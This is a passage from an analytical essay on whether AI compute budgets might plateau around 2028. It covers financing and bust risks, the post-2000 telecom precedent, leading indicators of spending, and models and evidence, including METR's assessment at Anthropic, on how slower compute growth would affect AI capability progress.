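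Debt makes the end of such a race more abrupt. If revenue disappoints, companies that have borrowed heavily may have to sell their chips quickly. Specialized AI hardware has few other buyers, so these sales push prices down and increase everyone's losses. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and committing money early makes a bust more likely, but large enough productivity gains from AI would sustain the boom. The model doesn't predict when a bust would happen.

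The BIS became more worried during 2026. *Financing the AI boom*, a January bulletin, described the risks to financial stability as moderate but said the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Its June annual report warned that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden loss of financing and a "protracted investment bust", as Fortune (2026) reported.

Much of the expected revenue also comes from a few young companies with long contracts. OpenAI has committed about $1.15 trillion to suppliers over the next decade, including $350 billion to Broadcom, $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft, according to Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom*. Spread evenly, that is $115 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's annualized revenue in February 2026. Some suppliers have also invested in OpenAI, including Nvidia ($30 billion) and Amazon ($50 billion).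 If OpenAI couldn't pay, these companies could lose both a customer and their investment.

A lab's budget can fall faster than the industry's. If investors had stopped funding OpenAI in February 2026, it would have had to cut its compute plans for the year by at least half to stay within its revenue.

Specialist cloud companies are exposed too. Bloomberg Intelligence recently cut its forecast of their 2027–2030 capex by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It cut its forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon by only 11% and 2%. Spending is still expected to rise, though by less, but the revisions show which companies would probably have to cut back first.

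### The telecom collapse after 2000

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the most worrying recent precedent. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes how new technology and deregulation led companies to build networks for demand they badly overestimated. Capital spending by US phone, wireless and cable companies doubled between 1996 and 2000, then fell 52% in three years, according to industry figures in *Broadband Investment Continues Trending Down in 2016* (Brogan, 2017). The table's figures for later years come from *Broadband Industry Sees 7.5% Drop in Capex in 2023* (Casper, 2024) and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report*.

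| Year | US telecom and cable capex | Share of the 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $55 billion | 47% |
| 2000 | $118 billion | 100% |
| 2003 | $57 billion | 48% |
| 2007 | $70 billion | 60% |
| 2014 | $78 billion | 66% |
| 2022 | about $102 billion | 87% |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 76% |

Spending was still below its peak 24 years later, even without adjusting for inflation. It may have fallen even faster among publicly traded telecom companies. Doms found in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* that their spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002.

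Business investment in information technology as a whole recovered much sooner. Doms reports that it fell 17% in 2001, barely changed in 2002 and rose 16% in 2003, which brought it within 4% of its level at the end of 2000. Because prices kept falling, that investment bought about 12% more than before the crash, and the part spent on computers bought about 66% more.

AI chips are more like those computers than like telecom networks. Optical fiber lasts for decades, so a company that has laid too much can stop buying it for years and still serve its customers. If an AI company stops buying chips, its aging fleet soon costs more to run than its competitors' newer ones. This makes a 20-year slump less likely for AI, but a sharp fall over two or three years is still possible.

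The hyperscalers' strong finances are only partly reassuring. The four largest US internet companies still generated $200 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capex) in 2025, down from $237 billion in 2024. But Quartz (2026) points out that the telecom bust started with mistaken demand forecasts, not weak balance sheets.

### Recovery from a lower level

If AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success, Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s, which would be followed by faster growth from a lower level. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov concludes that the largest projects of 2027 to 2029 would be a poor starting point for a forecast of steady growth, because most of the companies behind them, except possibly Google, might not survive.

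In Nesov's compromise estimate, the largest training system in 2050 costs six times as much as the largest in 2028, which requires growth of 8% to 9% a year. If budgets first fell by half, as telecom's did, and reached the bottom in 2031, they would then have to grow about 14% a year to reach the same level by 2050.

Nesov has also described a milder crash, in a discussion of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*. In this scenario the bubble bursts, but the compute used to train the largest models in 2031 is still at least a third of what it would otherwise have been. Companies such as Google survive, hire the failed companies' researchers and take over their nearly finished data centers. One company would need only 2 to 4 gigawatts for training by 2030 and the same amount for serving customers, which Nesov thought revenue of $40 to $80 billion a year could pay for. Anthropic's annualized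 revenue was already in that range by May 2026. Nesov adds that capital spending might "scale down gracefully" if the leading company earned only about $50 billion a year.

### What might prevent a bust

Todd thinks AI stocks could crash without compute spending falling much, especially because the hyperscalers have other sources of income. The specialist telecom companies of 2000 did not. This income protects the labs less, since they depend on hyperscalers and investors for funding.

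Unmet demand also cushions a drop in spending. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) notes that in November 2026, analysts were lowering their forecasts for AI spending while companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years. If one buyer cancels an order during a shortage, another can take the chips, so total purchases fall only once enough buyers leave the queue. However, many of the waiting customers depend on the same investors, so they could all leave at about the same time.

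Long contracts keep spending steady when a customer has a bad year but can still pay, and they let suppliers finish projects already under construction. They don't help much if the customer goes bankrupt. Contracts and unmet demand therefore make a fall in spending unlikely in 2027, but they protect less against a longer period of disappointing revenue.

### Compute in 2035 under the three paths

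To compare the paths, suppose that spending grows 1.7x a year until 2028 and price-performance improves 1.4x a year throughout. From 2029, spending follows one of three paths:

- **Taper:** the growth rate halves each year, from 70% to 35%, then 17.5%, and so on.
- **Stop:** spending stays at its 2028 level.
- **Fall and recovery:** spending follows US telecom capex after 2000, so it falls 52% by 2031 and is back to 60% of its peak by 2035.

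All figures are multiples of the 2028 level. A new training system takes a fixed share of each year's spending, and owners again keep chips for five years.

| Path | Yearly spending, 2035 | New training system, 2031 | New training system, 2035 | Installed compute, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taper | 1.9x | 4.7x | 20x | 32x |
| Stop | 1.0x | 2.7x | 11x | 18x |
| Fall and recovery | 0.6x | 1.3x | 6x | 10x |
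| No slowdown | 41x | 13x | 430x | 430x |

Compute in 2035 depends more on whether rapid spending growth ends around 2028 than on how it ends. New training systems that year are about three times as large after a taper as after a fall, a difference equal to about three and a half years of growth at the residual rate. With no slowdown, they are about 22 times as large as after a taper.

Whether spending slows gradually or abruptly matters more in the first few years. If spending fell, the training system built in 2030 would be about 10% smaller than the one built in 2029, and the 2031 system would only match the 2029 one. Installed compute would still triple between 2028 and 2031, so labs could have plenty of chips for experiments and customers even while their newest training systems had stopped growing.

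A fall in spending would probably change the other assumptions too. Chip prices would drop as demand weakened, which would help the surviving developers, but chip companies might cut research. The survivors could also take a larger share of total spending. If half as many companies were building frontier systems, each could build one twice as large, and the 2035 system would be about 13 times the size of the 2028 one. That is slightly larger than if spending had stopped rising and no company had failed.

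## Signs that budgets are levelling off

A spending plateau would appear in some figures years before it appeared in AI models. A chip factory planned today affects training runs several years from now, while a newly released model reflects spending decisions made at least a year ago.

| Sign | Rough lead over released models | Latest reading, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for chip-making machines | 2 to 5 years | Demand exceeds planned output in 2027 and 2028 |
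| Power and site contracts | 1.5 to 3 years | Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months |
| Company guidance | 1 to 1.5 years | Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, up from $115.8 billion |
| Chip sales | 9 to 12 months | Computing power sold grows 2.5x a year |
| Data center completions | 6 to 12 months | The record doubles every seven months, but will pause until late 2027 |
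| Labs' compute spending | About 6 months | Growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI |
| Compute of released models | None | No public estimate above Grok 4's |

The lead times are approximate. They combine the construction times given earlier with about three months to install chips and at least six months from switching them on to finishing training, which is Alderson's estimate.

The table shows how soon a change in each figure affects training, which may differ from how soon the figure changes after bad news. If investors lost confidence, a lab could cancel a contract within weeks, while makers of chip-making machines might stay busy with old orders for another year or two.

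### Factory orders and site contracts

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). That still wouldn't meet demand in either year, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). Some customers are already asking about orders for 2030 (MarketWatch, *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders*, 2026).

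Flat sales of ASML's chipmaking machines would not mean that chip production had stopped growing, because new machines add to the ones already in factories. Sales could also hold steady while demand fell, because demand is so far above supply that ASML could lose some customers and still sell every machine it can build. Postponed or cancelled orders would be an earlier warning than falling sales.

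Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers are more specific to AI. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold last quarter, so at that rate the commitments would last more than three years. Nvidia is evidently planning for much higher sales, though part of the increase in commitments probably reflects more expensive components.

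Contracts for power and sites show what labs and cloud companies intend to use. Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts the total for all its recent deals at $517 billion. Multi-year totals like these make spending look larger than it is. Spread evenly, the Amazon deal comes to about $10 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic already spends on compute.

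Many announced sites will never open. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* describes a Brookings analysis that assumes developers will complete about 183 of the 509 gigawatts of new US data centers announced or planned through 2032. If only about a third of planned capacity gets built in a boom, a few cancelled projects are weak evidence that budgets are levelling off. A frontier lab giving up a site already under construction would be stronger evidence.

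### Guidance and chip sales

Companies' spending plans cover the next few quarters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capex in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. That is an 11% rise in three months, or about 1.5x a year. But capex is a loose measure of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money pays for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

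Nvidia's guidance for next quarter implies that revenue per week will rise only about 4%, after total revenue grew 20% in the previous quarter. The forecast of $130 billion is 12% higher than last quarter's revenue, but the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Companies often set cautious targets, so this isn't yet a slowdown. Nvidia also assumes it will sell no data center computing chips to China, so a further fall in Chinese demand wouldn't affect the forecast.

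Nvidia's growth depends increasingly on customers other than hyperscalers. Its data center revenue grew 110% in a year, but revenue from these customers grew 195%, to $47.5 billion, which implies that revenue from hyperscalers grew about 70%. The faster-growing group includes specialist cloud companies, which would probably have to cut back first if borrowing became harder.

Chip sales measure the computing power that companies have bought. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. Because price-performance is improving 1.4x to 1.5x a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7x to 1.8x a year, and growth in computing power sold is still far from a plateau.

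Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. Sales figures also count chips that aren't yet running. Epoch AI notes that chips take time to deploy after they ship, and that some may never be deployed.

### Completed sites and lab spending

A data center's size limits the training systems that developers can use at one site. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers had grown fast enough to support 4x to 5x annual growth in the largest training runs.

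The growth rate of the single-site record, 3.3x a year, is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The next record-holders on its list are Google's Goodnight site in October 2027 (2.0 million H100-equivalents), QTS Cedar Rapids in November (3.5 million), and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 (3.7 million).

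Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend. Extending its trend line gives about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would put Hyperion three or four months behind that trend. The gap widens by the end of 2028, when the trend would reach about 18 million and the New Mexico site would have 5.1 million.

The lack of a listed successor to Hyperion doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown, because the list is always incomplete for later years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a planned site only after construction has started. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so builders may not yet have started on the site that will be largest in late 2028. If no successor were listed by early 2028, its absence would be harder to explain this way.

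Site size is also an imperfect guide to the size of training runs. A developer may divide a site among many jobs or link several sites for one run. If linking became common, the largest training systems could keep growing after the largest single sites had stopped.

Lab spending is closer to the quantity in the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply slower growth of about 2.5x.

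These totals also cover serving customers and running experiments, and growth in either can hide a plateau in training. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, and those agents run on chips that could otherwise train models.

Each lab's spending on research compute would be the most useful figure, but it is among the hardest to find. Epoch AI has enough data to separate research compute from other compute at only three companies: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic gave a more recent split in its filing to go public. If the company keeps publishing it, there will be a regular measure for at least one frontier developer.

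### Sold-out capacity and lower forecasts

Companies that rent out chips reported very strong demand in late 2026. Thoelcke quotes the chief executive of CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, as saying it is "largely sold out through 2027". Prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. The company raised its 2026 revenue guidance to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion, and it has contracts for another $132.5 billion, about ten times as much. Oracle's GPUs were in use 97.9% of the time, and its customers renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

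Demand may even be pulling further ahead of supply. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3x to 4x a year, while demand for them grows about 10x.

All of this makes a fall in total AI spending unlikely in the near term, but it is weaker evidence about training budgets. Customers using finished models could keep every chip busy even if labs stopped enlarging their training runs.

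The evidence that budgets are levelling off consists mostly of lower forecasts by outsiders rather than companies cancelling orders. Bloomberg Intelligence made the largest cut, lowering its spending forecast for specialist cloud companies by 40%, but it still expects their spending to rise. In November, the investor Stephanie Link suggested that companies might spend $3 to $4 trillion on data centers by 2030 instead of $7 trillion.

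Earlier forecasts of this kind were badly wrong. In August 2025, the research firm Omdia (2025) said growth in the market for AI data center chips was "likely peaking" and forecast sales of $286 billion in 2030. Nvidia's data center business alone now brings in about $430 billion a year, although this includes networking equipment.

Spending cuts by Chinese companies would matter less for the frontier, because their computing resources are much smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, for example, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Export controls could also reduce Chinese companies' purchases even while their budgets were growing.

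### Three false alarms

Chip sales can stall just before a new generation arrives, as buyers wait for better chips and factories switch production. This happened before the current boom. Epoch AI's sales estimates give these totals for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and their Chinese versions:

| Quarter | Chips sold | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 | $2.7 billion |
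| Q4 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Q1 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Q2 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 | $5.8 billion |
| Q4 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 | $11.4 billion |

In early 2023, the number of chips was down by a third and spending had been flat for most of a year. Computing power sold then grew almost fivefold in nine months. A similar lull may explain the recent hints of slower growth, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Those chips are now shipping, so a lull will no longer be a good explanation if growth stays slow through 2027.

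Rising component prices can make spending grow faster than compute. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If memory became 40% more expensive and chip designers kept the same percentage margin, chips would cost about 25% more. A developer that raised its budget by 25% would then get about the same number of chips as before. Tracking both spending and H100-equivalents would keep an observer from mistaking the flat chip count for a flat budget, or the higher spending for an expansion.

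The record for training compute can also look flat because nobody publishes a new one. If the largest runs have kept growing 4x to 5x a year since Grok 4, the largest so far has used about 3.5 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven to ten times as much as Grok 4. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone has done such a run.

A developer's total computing capacity is partial evidence of how much compute it uses for training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later. That capacity limited how large its training runs could have been, but much of it served customers.

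### Telling a frontier plateau from a wider slowdown

AI spending as a whole could level off while frontier labs take a larger share of the chips. The reverse is also possible, with labs holding training budgets flat while everyone else buys more chips to run finished models. Combining several measures helps to distinguish these cases:

| What is happening | Labs' research compute spending | Computing power sold | Rents for older chips |
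|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training budgets have levelled off | Flat for a year or more | Can still grow quickly | High or low, depending on other buyers |
| Only the wider industry has levelled off | Still rising | Grows about 1.4x a year | Probably falling |
| Chips are scarce | Rising | Grows more slowly than the money spent would normally allow | Rising |
| Buyers are waiting for new chips | Steady or rising | Flat for two to four quarters | Mostly steady |

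The readings from late 2026 fit the third row best. Labs' total spending is growing 3x to 4x a year and rents are rising, while the computing power sold is growing 2.5x.

A convincing case that frontier budgets have levelled off would start with research compute spending that stayed flat, after inflation, for at least four quarters at most of the leading developers. Those quarters should include the arrival of a new chip generation. The developers' next training systems should also cost no more than their current ones. Flat spending at one lab isn't enough, because its rivals may be growing at its expense.

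Confirming that training budgets have levelled off would then require evidence from released models, since a lab with a flat research budget can still enlarge its final runs for a while by doing fewer experiments. After one year of flat training budgets, the largest run would have grown about 1.4x instead of 4x to 5x. Estimates of training compute for closed models are too uncertain to establish that difference reliably, and a single small model is weak evidence, as GPT-5 showed. After two years, the largest run would have grown about 2x instead of 16x to 25x, a difference that even rough estimates could detect.

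Some of these tests will be hard to apply before 2028. The single-site record will probably stop rising for most of 2027 whatever happens to budgets, and models trained at the next record-holding sites are unlikely to appear before mid-2028.

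## How slower compute growth would affect AI progress

Developers can use more compute for training runs, which usually produces more capable models, or for experiments that lead to better training methods. If spending stopped rising, the compute available for both would grow more slowly.

Algorithmic progress makes training more efficient. If efficiency rises 3.5x in a year, a training run can match one that used 3.5 times as much compute a year earlier. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency. With training compute growing 4x a year and efficiency growing 3.5x, effective compute grows 14x a year.

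How much a plateau would slow AI progress depends mostly on whether algorithmic progress would continue without fast-growing compute for experiments.

### A model of compute and capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth slowed. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

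The model has four quantities: time horizon (*Y*), training compute (*C*), experimental compute (*E*) and the efficiency of training methods (*A*). All growth rates below are logarithmic, so growth of 4x a year counts as ln 4, or 1.39.

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute: *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*), where *F* can be any smooth function.
2. It follows that growth in *Y* = *ε* × (growth in *C* + growth in *A*). Here *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and methods stay the same.
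3. Experiments improve the methods, but improvements get harder to find. The model expresses this as growth in *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β, with λ and β both positive. As *A* rises, keeping progress steady takes more and more experiments.
4. Growth in *A* therefore settles at (λ ÷ β) × growth in *E*. If experiments grew faster than this, progress would speed up until the harder search for improvements cancelled the gain.
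5. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then growth in *Y* = *ε* × (1 + λ ÷ β) × *g*.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If λ ÷ β is fixed, *ε* must have been constant too, which makes *F* a power law. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the power law will continue to hold, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

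Their estimate of *ε* is 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same methods gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With compute growing 4x a year, these values imply that algorithmic progress is 3.7x a year and that time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the measured seven. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to about 1.5x a year too.

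### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *ε* is constant using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same training methods but differ in size. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If *ε* is constant, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for every family.

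The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used a single slope for all of them. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, that slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the larger models less data relative to their size. The ratio of data to model size has probably stayed closer to constant in the frontier models that METR tracks. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (the model's error in predicting text), which raised the R² to 0.949.

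The test covers only two families, and the line still bends slightly at the top. It also provides no evidence about steps 3 and 4, because the methods within each family don't change. The claim that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to experimental compute is based on an economic model of research and on two trends that rose together between 2019 and 2025, when many other things in AI also grew steadily.

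### Forecasts and a worked example

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterward. Models reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years.

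Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. Suppose compute growth falls from 4x to 1.5x a year, close to the 1.55x compromise for a long slowdown. The growth rate of time horizons falls by a factor of ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5, or 3.4, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 24 months. Each remaining doubling then takes 17 months longer, and a milestone three doublings away comes more than four years late.

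The time horizon has recently grown faster than the seven-month trend. It has doubled every 129 days since 2023 in METR's data up to April 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. The table applies the same calculation to both rates.

| Compute growth after the slowdown | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 129 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (no slowdown) | 7 months | 4 months |
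| 2.1x (budgets still grow 1.5x) | 13 months | 8 months |
| 1.5x | 24 months | 14 months |
| 1.4x (flat budgets) | 29 months | 17 months |
| 1.3x (flat budgets, slower hardware progress) | 37 months | 22 months |

The faster trend also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. The longest time horizon in April 2026 was about 17 hours, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it would reach a working month around June 2027, before most forecasts of a compute slowdown. At that rate, it would be nearly two working years by the end of 2028, and a compute plateau then would mainly delay projects that take a person several years.

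### If research also depends on people

The model treats compute as the only input to research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. It also leaves out human researchers, whom a developer could keep hiring during a plateau.

Whitfill and colleagues test the effect of this second omission in an appendix. They give research labor about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute the other third, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because labor affects only the algorithmic half of progress, and because staff had been growing much more slowly than compute.

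Labor matters more when the slowdown is larger. The next table uses the drop in compute growth from 4x to 1.5x a year. Its first row assumes that algorithmic progress stays at 3.5x a year regardless of compute growth. The second row uses the appendix's values, and the third uses the original model.

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 129 days |
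|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff growth | 11 months | 7 months |
| Compute and a growing staff | 18 months | 11 months |
| Compute alone | 24 months | 14 months |

Even in the first row, time horizon grows about 37% more slowly, because training runs are no longer growing as fast. The second row may overestimate hiring, since a developer whose budget has stopped rising would struggle to expand its staff 60% a year. If labor growth slowed as much as compute growth, the result would match the third row.

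### If the return on compute changes

A constant *ε* means that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. The slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that this return may shrink. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, the R² rose to 0.972. That is only weak evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But the forecast is very sensitive to diminishing returns. With the new curve, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

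A shortage of text could also reduce the return on compute. *Slowdown After 2028* considers mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They reach a given quality with less compute than ordinary models but need more data. A model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token would ideally train on about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. At that ratio, the run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov projected for 2028 would need about 1,400 trillion tokens.

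Developers could reach 1,400 trillion tokens by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. But in one experiment that Nesov cites, repeated text was nearly as useful as new text only up to about five repetitions, and somewhat useful up to about 15. Nesov therefore expects the second 2,000-fold increase in compute to improve this kind of training less than the first, unless developers find other uses for the compute, such as training on video.

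Nesov also doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would do more than bring out abilities a model already had. In the study behind this doubt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given a few attempts at a problem, but the original models did better when given enough attempts (between 8 and 400, depending on the benchmark).

Later results are more encouraging. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that capabilities had accelerated on three of its four measures at about the time developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. These models showed a one-time jump, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI also notes that developers began using more compute to run their models at about the same time, so better training may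 not explain all of the acceleration.

Training compute didn't start growing two to three times as fast in those years, so the ratio between compute growth and capability growth must have changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, concludes that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find new methods that need only a fraction of their training compute. But finding such methods takes experiments, and research compute was growing quickly throughout. The ratio might change again, in either direction, when spending stops rising.

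### The lag between compute and progress

The model's long-run result leaves out the time progress takes to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues think the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly and somewhat longer during a slowdown. They also leave out the delay between getting new chips and releasing a model trained on them.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a longer lag. If compute growth falls sharply by 2029, they think progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use much larger training systems and find enough data for them. Returns from experiments on a fixed amount of compute also diminish only gradually. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate, since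 companies would partly compensate by using what they already had more efficiently.

The equation in step 3 shows what this guess implies. If experimental compute has been growing 4x a year and suddenly stops growing, algorithmic progress falls to half its old rate after

years = 1 ÷ (λ × ln 4)

This gives about nine months if λ is 1, meaning that doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of progress. It gives 2.4 years if λ is 0.3, meaning that doubling the number of experiments speeds up progress by only 23%. The commenter's guess is therefore reasonable if extra experiments help much less than the first ones did, which could easily be true because researchers presumably run their most promising experiments first.

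A lag of this length would make the effect of a plateau hard to judge at first. AI would keep improving at nearly the old pace for a year or two after compute growth slowed, so people might wrongly conclude that compute had never mattered much.

### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on what drives progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Parker Whitfill, who also led the work on the compute model, was one of the four authors.

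METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

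The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since. METR's best estimate is that the pace increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

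Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. This is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, because some of its speed-up would then have come from catching up. It is too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up has to come from better methods. Suppose the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which used to grow 14x a year (4x from larger runs times 3.5x from better methods). Doubling the index's pace would then require effective compute to grow 14², or 196x, a year. With training compute still growing 4x, algorithmic progress would have to reach 49x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three times its old rate,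 at the top of Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

If METR is right, capability growth is not proportional to compute growth, at least while AI is taking over more of the research. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but training compute kept growing at its usual 4x to 5x a year, and that growth would still contribute to progress until a plateau ended it.

Another possible explanation is a single unusually large training run. Before METR's report, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, might have improved so much because of an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Mythos and no lasting change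 in the pace of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Research compute and the credit for the speed-up

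Ruling out training compute still leaves research compute as a possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes research labor twice as productive. If research compute stays on its old path, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If Anthropic also doubles its research compute relative to that path, the rate of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the gain and the extra compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, and applying this split to that 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

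The calculation estimates how much research compute Anthropic would have had reason to add. The company may have added much less, because it would have had to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and serving customers. In that case, more of the progress would be due to AI.

The split matters for a plateau because a developer on a flat budget can't keep adding research compute this way. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the speed of progress without extra compute would require 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5, times as much effective labor, instead of twice as much. More capable AI might supply that labor, but researchers would have many more ideas than they had the compute to test.

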